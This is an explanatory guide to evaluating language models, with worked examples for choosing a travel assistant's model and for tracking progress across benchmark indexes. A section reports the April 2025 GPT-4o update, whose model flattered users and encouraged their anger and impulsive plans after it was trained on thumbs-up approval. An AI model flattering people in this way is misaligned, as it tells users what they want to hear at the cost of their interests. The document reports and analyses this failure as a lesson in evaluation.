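| Hugging Face | GPT-4 and paid raters | 4 | Same order | Correlations of 0.33 to 0.60 |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4 and mostly graduate students | 6 | | 66% with ties, 85% without |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Automated grader and professionals | Leading models of 2025 | | 66%, with half credit for some ties |
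| Chiang and colleagues | Arena visitors and graduate students | Two pairs | Same winner in both | 73% to 83% |
| Ba and colleagues | Majority of 17 model judges and arena visitors | Many | | 66% |
| Dubois and colleagues | Length-controlled AlpacaEval and arena votes | 38 | Spearman 0.98 | |
| LMSYS | Arena-Hard and arena votes | 20 | Spearman 0.94, or 0.77 with another judge | |
| LMSYS | MT-Bench and arena votes | 20 | Spearman 0.91, but few pairs clearly separated | |
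| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Newer Arena-Hard and arena votes | 22 | Kendall 0.48, about 74% of pairs | |
| Artificial Analysis and IT之家 | Index of tests and arena votes, autumn 2026 | 5 leading models | Spearman −0.5 | |
| The same two lists | The same, with two weaker models added | 7 | Spearman 0.46 | |

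## Choosing a model for a consumer product

Public rankings can put different models first, and none measures how well a model serves a particular company's customers. A product team can still use them to narrow the field, but then it needs to run its own tests. Running the cheap tests first saves money because only one or two candidates reach the slow, expensive ones.

A company that sells flights and hotels through an app might want to know whether to replace the model behind its assistant. The assistant handles about 200,000 conversations a month, answering questions about trips and changing bookings.

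| Step | What it can rule out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the task and the costly errors | Models that can't meet a fixed requirement, such as a language | The team may overlook an important error |
| 2. Make a shortlist from public rankings, prices and speeds | Models that are clearly too weak, expensive or slow | A highly ranked model may be bad at this task |
| 3. Build a few hundred prompts | Results that reflect someone else's users | Customers may start asking for other things |
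| 4. Score the answers with a model judge, checked against people | Candidates that are clearly worse on ordinary requests | The judge may miss factual errors |
| 5. Send risky cases to experts | Models that often make serious errors | Rare errors may not appear |
| 6. Run an A/B test | Changes that noticeably worsen the chosen outcome | The outcome may not capture the harm |
| 7. Keep monitoring | A sudden decline that nobody notices | Slow changes are hard to explain |

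### Stating the task and the costly errors

The team first writes down what the assistant has to do and which errors would be serious. A dull restaurant suggestion does little harm, but wrongly telling a family that they don't need visas, or cancelling the wrong booking, could ruin a trip.

The travel company should also set limits before seeing any results, because it may be tempted to relax them later for a favourite model. It might require answers to start within three seconds and cost less than three cents each. It might also reject any model that makes more than one serious error in 100 risky questions.

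### Making the shortlist

The overall ranking is only a rough guide. In Arena's text ranking of November 2026, the first model had an expected win rate of 56% against the 22nd, so a cheaper model much lower on the list may satisfy customers almost as often. Rankings for search or agent work are closer to the travel assistant's job, and so is TauBench, where the model acts as an airline's agent.

Suppose each answer requires the model to read 3,000 tokens and write 400. A large model priced at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written costs 2.5 cents an answer. A small one priced at $0.50 and $2 costs 0.23 cents. A million answers a month would cost $25,000 with the large model and $2,300 with the small one, so the large model has to be worth an extra $22,700 a month to the company.

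Even a leading model can be too slow for a consumer product. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 took nearly four minutes to begin an answer. Much shorter delays also matter. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of programming assistants, found that the longer programmers waited for a pair of suggestions, the less often they accepted one.

Extra thinking time may also bring little benefit. Scale AI found that models with extended thinking did not consistently beat versions without it in everyday conversation. The team could therefore treat the same model at low and high thinking settings as separate candidates. Suppose it ends up with three candidates, A, B and C, to compare with its current model.

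### Building the prompts

The company already has real conversations, but many contain only greetings and simple requests that any model can handle. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose more informative cases for an assistant at Meta. They removed duplicates, templates and single-turn conversations, and kept a range of languages and uses. A language model then read each conversation and rated every user turn on whether the next answer could materially change the user's progress and whether weak and strong assistants would probably answer differently.

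They cut each conversation at its most important turn, threw away the original answer and had every candidate write a new one. For the travel company, that turn might come when a customer who has mentioned two separate tickets asks, "My first flight is late, so what happens to my connection?" A weak model may forget that the tickets are separate. However, the language model sees how the conversation ended, so it may favour problems that are obvious only in hindsight.

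The travel company could take 200 ordinary conversations this way and write another 100 prompts about its costly errors. It should report the two sets separately, because a combined average can misrepresent actual use. If a model gives acceptable answers to 85% of the ordinary prompts and 70% of the risky ones, its average over all 300 is 80%. But if only 5% of real conversations are risky, the average weighted by actual use is about 84%. The ordinary set is also harder than everyday traffic because it includes only important turns, so both figures are better for comparing candidates than for predicting how often customers will be happy.

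### Testing the product as deployed

A model's answers depend on the software around it, such as its system prompt, search tools and filters, and can also depend on the user. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) show in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* that the same model can answer the same prompt differently in a logged-in user's session than through access that keeps no history. The travel company should therefore run its prompts in a test copy of its own app, using accounts with realistic bookings and saved preferences.

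A test before the US midterm elections of November 2026 shows how much products can differ on a narrow factual task. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), from the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two kinds of AI answer in Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which a company without any customers yet could also do.

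In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics got a stated fact wrong or gave outdated information. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. A reader of the general rankings would hardly have expected Claude to do worse than the other two, since Anthropic's models were near the top of several rankings that autumn.

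Gaps this large are easy to detect. If one product gets 33 of 100 questions wrong and another gets 10, the difference is about four times its standard error. The travel company could run such a test on baggage rules or refund terms in a day or two, and should include questions in every language it serves. In the election test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

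NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic objected to part of the method. The company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The non-profit replied that it had got comparable results on the website, which suggests that the interface was not the main cause of the results.

Fortune (2024) quoted a Meta spokesman who called the findings of an earlier election test "meaningless" because they didn't exactly mirror what a person using a chatbot would normally see. That was too dismissive, since other companies build products on the developer interface and their customers see its answers. But AlgorithmWatch, which has run its own election tests, concedes that testing through the developer interface isn't fully realistic. A company that builds on this interface shouldn't assume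 that it gets the public chatbot's safeguards.

The definition of an error also matters. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on another study from that year, in which nearly a third of the answers about voting from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. Counting incomplete answers as errors is stricter than counting only wrong ones, so the two error rates aren't comparable. The travel company should probably count an answer as a failure if it gives the right visa rule but omits the six-week processing time.

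### Scoring the answers and calling in experts

Once the team has checked a model judge's verdicts against human ones, it can use the judge to compare each candidate with the current model on the 200 ordinary prompts. Suppose the candidates' win rates are 61% for A, 56% for B and 38% for C. With 200 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. The team drops C, which is clearly worse than the current model, but can't yet tell whether A is better than B.

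Experts, such as a visa specialist and experienced booking staff, check both models' answers to the 100 risky prompts. If checking an answer takes ten minutes, they need about 33 hours, which costs about $2,000 at $60 an hour. Suppose they find four serious errors in A's answers and none in B's.

If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. But A has exceeded the limit of one serious error, so the team could reject it or try to repair it without having to prove that it is worse. If all four errors concern passport rules for children, letting the assistant look up those rules in an official database may solve the problem, and the team could test the fix with new prompts.

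Chi and colleagues found that chat models were poor at filling a gap in the middle of existing code, mostly because they repeated code or got the format wrong. Letting the models write a longer passage and then trimming the overlap raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%. A team that rejected Llama after the first test would have done so largely because of its formatting.

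B made no serious errors, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, because when none of *n* answers contains an error, the true rate could be up to about 3/*n*. If 5% of the company's 200,000 monthly conversations are risky, up to about 300 a month could contain a serious error.

### Comparisons inside an application

A company can also let its customers compare models while they use the product. For example, Copilot Arena, an add-on for a popular code editor, shows programmers suggestions from two models, one above the other and in random order, once both are ready. Programmers vote by accepting the top suggestion with Tab or the bottom one with Shift+Tab, or they can ignore both and keep typing.

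In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, 0.48 with its general ranking and between −0.15 and 0.10 with three automatic coding tests. With about ten models, a correlation of 0.1 is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the exact figures mean little, but the ranking clearly differed from every public one.

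Differences in the tasks probably explain part of this. Only 18% of the programmers' tasks resembled the algorithm puzzles that fill many coding tests. When Chi and colleagues compared puzzle-like tasks with work on websites and servers, 28 of 90 win rates between pairs of models changed substantially. Only six did when they compared Python with other programming languages. A team writing test prompts for a coding product should therefore focus more on covering the right kinds of task than on including every language.

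*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach in two consumer apps, one for chatting with fictional characters and one for everyday tasks. At random points in a conversation, the app shows two or three anonymous answers and the user picks the best. Flooding the system with dishonest votes is harder than on an open site because the system decides when a comparison appears and users usually have to register.

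Wang and colleagues' data contain 501,003 comparisons by 46,611 users, but 98% come from one app, apparently the character chat. The ranking therefore mostly reflects entertaining conversation, and they don't compare it with public rankings. They warn that a model that wins in one app may lose in the other. They also discard answers in which a model refuses to help. A travel company should keep those, since a customer who is refused help with changing a flight has had a bad experience.

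Asking customers to compare answers from two models takes fewer people than an A/B test because each person judges both models. But it interrupts customers and doubles the cost of answering each question used in the test. It also records which answer customers liked, which may not be the one that helped them.

### Running the A/B test

An A/B test shows what happens when customers use one model without seeing the alternative. Lambert calls it the gold standard, though the company must already have a product to run it in. The travel company should randomize by customer rather than by conversation, so that nobody switches models halfway through planning a trip.

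Suppose 60% of users now say they are satisfied, and the company would adopt B for a rise to 62%. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of users in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.60 and *p*₂ is 0.62, which gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2356) / 0.0004, or about 9,300 in each group. Planning for 9,500 leaves a little room for lost records.

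| Satisfied users rise from 60% to | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 61% | 37,500 |
| 62% | 9,300 |
| 63% | 4,100 |
| 65% | 1,500 |
| 70% | 350 |

If only 5% of users answer the question, the company needs 190,000 users in each group to get 9,500 answers, and those who respond may be unusually pleased or angry. Measuring an outcome that the app can record for everyone, such as whether a booking change went through, avoids both problems.

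If 5,700 of 9,500 users are satisfied with the current model and 5,890 of 9,500 with model B, satisfaction is 2 percentage points higher with B. The standard error is about 0.7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 3.4 points. B is probably better, but the improvement may be too small to justify the price of a more expensive model.

The team should fix the length of the test in advance. Checking the results five times and stopping at the first significant one raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. The test should also cover whole weeks, because people who book business trips on Monday may have different needs than families planning holidays on Sunday.

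### Predicting the result of an A/B test

Even Meta can't run an A/B test on every candidate model. Li and colleagues report that each test takes seven days and settles only a few of the comparisons their teams want to make, so they tried to predict A/B test results from answers to 4,832 fixed prompts.

A classifier was trained to predict from a conversation whether the user would start a new session within six hours. It then scored each candidate model's answers, and a calibration step converted the difference between two candidates' scores into an expected change in engagement over seven days.

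They checked the predictions against 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, using F1, which combines the share of predicted changes that were correct with the share of significant changes that the method found. The calibrated predictions scored 81.1% and never got the direction of a change wrong, while the classifier's raw scores got 34.3% and predicted the wrong direction 31 times.

On an earlier set of comparisons, which included data used to develop the method, the raw scores had looked almost as good as the calibrated ones, at 75.8% against 82.9%. A company with its own offline score should therefore test it on experiments that weren't used to build it. The predictions were also less accurate when the two models were similarly capable, as they usually are on a good shortlist.

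A small company won't have enough past experiments to calibrate such a system, but it can still record which model scored higher in its offline tests and which one won the A/B test. If the two often differ, either the prompts or the judge needs improving.

### Choosing what to measure

| Outcome | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, such as a thumbs-up | A quick sign of whether people liked an answer | Few people vote, and they may like flattery or miss an error |
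| Task completed | A direct check, such as whether the right flight was changed | It works only for tasks with a definite result |
| Return visits | A view of the whole experience | People may return because the first answer failed |
| Complaints | Evidence of serious failures | They are rare, arrive late and miss people who simply leave |

Return visits are a better measure for a general assistant than for a travel assistant. A customer who comes back within six hours may be enjoying the planning or trying to undo a wrong booking, and one who books a holiday they are happy with may not return for a year. For a travel company, completed tasks are the best main measure, and votes can help explain the result.

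The company can set a limit on the new model's complaint rate, but checking it takes a large A/B test. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 complaints per 1,000 users takes about 23,500 users in each group. With 9,500 in each group, the company would expect about 10 complaints in one and 19 in the other, a difference that chance could easily hide. An A/B test designed to measure satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for the expert review.

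### The GPT-4o update that passed its A/B test

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through a process that included most of the steps above.

The company had run offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, along with safety tests that focused mainly on malicious use. Its experts had also talked with the model. In a small A/B test, the company measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The offline results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update.

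Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, so the company had no sycophancy score to weigh against the good results. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Part of the problem was that OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It then used the same kind of ratings in the A/B test to judge the result. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a measure of approval, so the test was weak evidence that the update helped people. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted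 that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The fault was clear by Sunday. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised several changes:

- **Grounds for blocking a release:** Problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts can now stop a launch, even if the A/B results are good and the evidence is only an expert's judgment.
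- **New tests:** Sycophancy became part of the checks before release, and the company said it would improve its other offline tests and A/B experiments.
- **Earlier users:** Some updates would first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- **Announcements:** The company would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

These changes still leave the people in charge with a difficult judgment, since testers will sometimes dislike a good model. A reasonable response to a vague worry is to test it. If someone at the travel company feels that B is too agreeable, the team can write 50 prompts in which a customer proposes a bad plan, such as changing airports in London in 90 minutes, and count how often each model objects.

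### Monitoring after launch

Prompts collected before launch can catch only the failures that someone thought to test for. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using the same automatic checks before and after release, so that a difference in results points to something new. The travel company could, for instance, check every answer for a valid booking number and each week have staff read 100 random conversations and every complaint.

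The team also needs a rule for when to investigate a drop in satisfaction. With 1,000 ratings a week and a usual satisfaction rate of 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. If the team investigates every week that falls more than two standard errors below normal, it will have about one false alarm a year. Waiting for a drop of three standard errors, to about 55%, will make false alarms very rare, but the team may take longer to notice a real decline.

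When satisfaction falls, the cause may be the model, the customers' expectations or a strike at an airport. Rerunning the original 300 prompts can help separate these. If the answers are worse, the provider may have changed the model or someone may have edited the system prompt. If they are as good as before, the team should look for new kinds of request and add some to the set.

The company should release the new model in stages and keep the old one ready. OpenAI needed about a day to restore its previous version, even though it still had that version. If a company rents its model, the provider may have withdrawn the old version, so the company should know which other candidate passed the tests and could replace the new model.

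## Tracking the best models over time

People who track the field have to keep comparing this month's models with last year's, whereas a product team can stop once it has chosen a model. Tracking requires a scale that keeps its meaning from year to year, room for scores to rise, results soon after each release, and the same settings for every model. None of the four kinds of evaluation meets all of these needs.

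| | Fixed scale | Room at the top | Speed with new models | Same settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic leaderboard | Yes, until the organisers change the tests | Usually a few years at most | Hours to days | Yes, if one evaluator runs every model |
| Expert human evaluation | Only with saved answers as a reference, because raters' standards drift | Plenty, on difficult work | Weeks | Yes, if the organisers run the models |
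| MT-Bench and its successors | Only while the judge and the reference model stay the same | Little, once models nearly always beat the reference | Hours | Yes |
| Arena | No, because scores are relative | No ceiling, but many prompts are easy | Days to weeks | Not always, since effort levels differ |

Benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, leaving little room to measure further improvement, according to *Interpreting ECI*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI to its own index. A fixed reference model causes a similar problem, since a model that wins 95% of comparisons against it can gain only five more percentage points. Comparing models with professionals, as GDPval does, sets a more demanding standard but takes about 2,000 hours of expert time per model.

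Keeping settings equal across models is harder now that most leading models offer several effort levels. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 29 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort. That difference is larger than the 26-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5, which led the index in October 2026, and the open-weight model GLM-5.3.

The evaluator also has to stay the same. Surge AI, a data company, created GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents. Surge sends models the original files, while Artificial Analysis extracts the text first and uses another model as the judge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* therefore warns readers not to compare the two companies' scores directly.

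### How quickly Humanity's Last Exam filled up

When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, the best score was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The tools probably explain only part of the gain, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% without them on a refined version of the exam.

Percentages are a poor measure of how fast models improved, because a point is usually harder to gain near the top or bottom of a test than in the middle. In log-odds, which adjust for this, going from 8% to 20% is as large a step as from 50% to 74%. If the log-odds keep rising at their average rate since the exam appeared, the best score will pass 90% in about seven months, around June 2027. This is only a rough guess from two scores obtained with different settings, but anyone who relies on the exam should already be looking for a replacement.

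The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made Humanity's Last Exam, call the refined version HLE-Diamond. It has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning half, but on the knowledge half Opus 5.5 scores 58% and GPT-6 Astra scores 50%. The reasoning half will probably saturate first, and the total score will then mostly show which model knows more.

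Scores on the new version aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Artificial Analysis used to run the exam with 2,158 text-only questions, while 272 of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions include an image. A model that can't read images gets only the text of those questions, so it could lose up to 27 points for reasons unrelated to its knowledge or reasoning.

### What goes into a combined index

A combined index averages many tests, so it can still separate models after one of them saturates. Version 5 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, launched in October 2026, combines nine tests. Those with private questions or answers make up 60% of the weight.

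| Test | Weight | What the model does | How it is marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Completes tasks in a business project lasting several weeks | Model judges, using rubrics and pairwise comparisons |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Operates simulated business software | Program |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answers questions about long documents | Model judge with a rubric |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes real open-source software | Program and model judge |
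| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Does computing tasks by typing commands | Program |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Carries out steps of scientific research | Program |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solves research-level physics problems | Program |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Recalls facts without making them up | Known answers, matched by a model |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answers expert questions | Known answers, matched by a model |

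Each test adds its score multiplied by its weight to a model's total. Opus 5.5's 46% on FrontierCode, for instance, accounts for 6.9 of its 58 points. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. A rating of 1800 becomes 65%, which adds 9.75 points.

The leading model can depend on how the index is weighted. In October, Opus 5.5 was one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra overall, but Astra did better on both science tests. If science made up half of the index instead of a quarter, Astra would lead by one to two points. Someone who follows AI mainly for its effect on research should look at the science scores separately.

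### How a revision breaks the series

Artificial Analysis often changes the tests in its Intelligence Index. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that version 4, from January 2026, dropped three popular tests, including MMLU-Pro. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed a subset of GPQA because models had saturated it. The company had held back updates to keep the index stable during several major releases, but decided models were improving too quickly to wait for version 5.

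Replacing a saturated test in an index with a harder one can lower a model's total even though the model hasn't changed. If the test makes up a tenth of the index and the model scores 95% on the old test but 45% on the new one, its total falls by 5 points. Something like this happened at the top of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first in August with 63 points. In October, its successor, Opus 5.5, led version 5 of the index with 58. Joining the two scores on a chart would make the best models appear to be getting worse.

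A revision can also change the distances between models. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5, where it was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released its weights. It is more likely that the older tests had become too easy to show the difference than that leaked questions had been inflating the open models' scores. Leaks should have made the gap widest on the private tests, but it was widest on HLE-Diamond, at 31 points, and Terminal-Bench-Science, at 29, both of which anyone can download.

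Organisers can also make a test harder by removing its easiest questions. For CritPt, Artificial Analysis leaves out 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models solved them on all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and 72% of the rest would score 84% on the full set but 72% on Artificial Analysis's reduced set. Both scores are correct, so readers need to know which set a score comes from.

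### Joining old and new tests on one scale

In *AI Trends*, Artificial Analysis uses its Intelligence Index for current rankings and its newer Progress Index for charts over time. The Progress Index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

Epoch AI uses the same approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines more than 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a test:

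expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* is the test's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

Models that have taken both an old test and a new one link the two. Suppose the old test has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 73% on it has a capability of about 140. If the same model scores 27% on a new test with the same slope, the new test's difficulty is about 150. A later model that scores 95% on the old test and 73% on the new one has a capability of about 160. Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, but the reasoning is the same. Low scores on a hard new test raise the estimate of its difficulty rather than lowering the estimates of the models' capabilities.

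The slope also affects how long a test stays useful. Epoch estimates that WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two of the tests in the index, are equally difficult. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating similar models, but models pass through its useful range much faster as they improve.

Epoch AI's index has no maximum score and is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes about half the time. At 5 points per doubling, the 20-point gap between the two models corresponds to four doublings, or tasks 16 times as long.

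Epoch requires at least four benchmark results to score a model, so a new model may have to wait. Old scores also shift slightly as results for other models arrive. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* proposes describing the difficulty of each question instead, so that adding a model doesn't change other models' scores. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* questions using a single scale, because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, and tries measuring four skills instead.

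The order of models on such a scale is much more reliable than the distances between them, so it is safer to claim that one model is ahead of another than that progress was twice as fast this year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a similar scale to estimate that the price of AI of constant quality falls by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Leaving out tests with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998), but it moved the price estimate by 0.49 log points, two thirds of its size.

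### Reading arena scores across the years

An arena score measures a model only relative to other models, so it can be misleading in long-term comparisons even though it has no maximum. If every company replaced its model with one that was better by the same amount, the gaps between the scores would stay the same. The improvement would show only in votes comparing the new models with older ones.

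Comparisons between models released years apart depend on a chain of opponents. Suppose a 2024 model wins 70% of votes against a 2023 model, a 2025 model wins 70% against the 2024 one, and a 2026 model wins 70% against the 2025 one. Each 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of 147 rating points, so the newest model is about 440 points above the oldest and has an expected win rate of 93% against it, even if nobody has compared the two directly.

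Errors in each step would add up along the chain. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of the same model were more lopsided than their scores predicted, implying a gap 1.37 times as large. If every step in this example compared two such versions, the total gap based on votes against unrelated models would be only about 320 points, for a win rate of 86%. The chain also mixes votes from different years, when visitors asked different questions.

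Subtracting scores from tables published at different times is unreliable, because the organisers can set the scale at any level they like and have changed how they calculate scores. GPT-4 had 1227 points in mid-2023 and Gemini 4 Carbon had 1527 in November 2026, but this 300-point difference doesn't establish the 85% win rate for Gemini that it would imply within a single table. Comparing the two models requires scores for both from the same calculation.

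### Whether ordinary prompts still separate the best models

The top arena scores have moved much closer together. In the mid-2023 table, the first model was 97 points ahead of the fourth, which gave it an expected win rate of 64% against that model. In November 2026 the gap was 16 points, for an expected win rate of 52%. Some of this narrowing is expected because many more companies now make good models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes a shrinking gap between the top models.

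Similar ability can't be the whole explanation, though. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index and GLM-5.3 scored 32, yet their Arena text scores imply that Opus 5.5 would beat GLM-5.3 only 53% of the time. Fable 5.2 also tied in text scores with Claude Opus 4.6, a model nine months older. Together, these results suggest that most everyday requests have become too easy to show which leading model is best.

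Easy prompts can still separate models if the evaluator measures how reliably each model succeeds. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple text and image prompts, arranged in groups of four related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

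Small differences between models grow when a model has to be right every time. If two models succeed on 96% and 98% of attempts, they get four independent attempts all right 85% and 92% of the time, so a 2-point gap becomes a 7-point gap. A visitor voting on one conversation will seldom see a failure that happens 3% of the time, but someone who uses the model every day will. However, 73% of the wrong answers in the study involved visual perception, so the study is weaker evidence about written conversation.

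### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Most of the evidence that models are improving quickly comes from tasks with checkable results. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think there is "a growing chasm" between performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. They are concerned with forecasts that AI will automate AI research. Most tests of that ability use easily verified tasks, on which models have improved rapidly. But when agents wrote complete research papers in an open-ended trial, expert reviewers clearly rejected them.

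Such a gap is plausible because developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts that a program grades, while feedback on a research paper is slow and experts may disagree about it. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) argues that the industry has a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to create meaningful tests of the best models.

Showing that the gap is growing is harder, because a trial that ends in rejection shows a gap at only one moment. Only repeated trials, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run, can show whether it widens. Reviewers who can only accept or reject may also miss progress, because a paper can improve a lot and still be too weak to accept. Graded ratings, with some unlabelled papers from earlier trials mixed in, would detect that improvement.

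If Kapoor and colleagues are right, someone who follows only tests with checkable results will overestimate how fast AI is improving at work in general. About two thirds of the Intelligence Index's weight is on tests with known answers or results that a program can check. Only AA-Briefcase, which has 15% of the weight, compares the overall quality of finished work, and its judges are also AI models. Epoch leaves Elo-style tests out of its index because the formula requires scores between 0 and 1. Someone who follows only the arena's text ranking could wrongly conclude that progress has nearly stopped.

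### A recommended set of measures

Using several measures makes both mistakes easier to catch. When Epoch investigated whether progress had sped up, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, it used four, including its own index and METR's time horizon. For regular tracking, these five cover most needs:

| Measure | Role | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index or the Progress Index | Shows the pace of improvement over years | Take all scores from the latest table, and include the margins of error |
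| Intelligence Index | Shows which models lead now | Compare scores only within one version, and note the effort level |
| Two or three hard tests, each run by one evaluator | Show what the leaders have got better at | Choose a replacement before the best score reaches 90% |
| Arena's rankings for expert prompts, front-end work and agents | Show what users prefer on harder requests | Look at the gaps between scores, not the places |
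| Open-ended projects that experts judge | Show whether gains on checkable tests carry over to other work | Repeat them about twice a year, with some earlier work mixed in |

When one test replaces another, it is worth running both on at least five models of different strength so that the shared results can link the two series of scores. If scores on tasks with checkable answers rise while experts see no improvement in open-ended work, a tracker should publish the two results separately, because an average would hide the difference.
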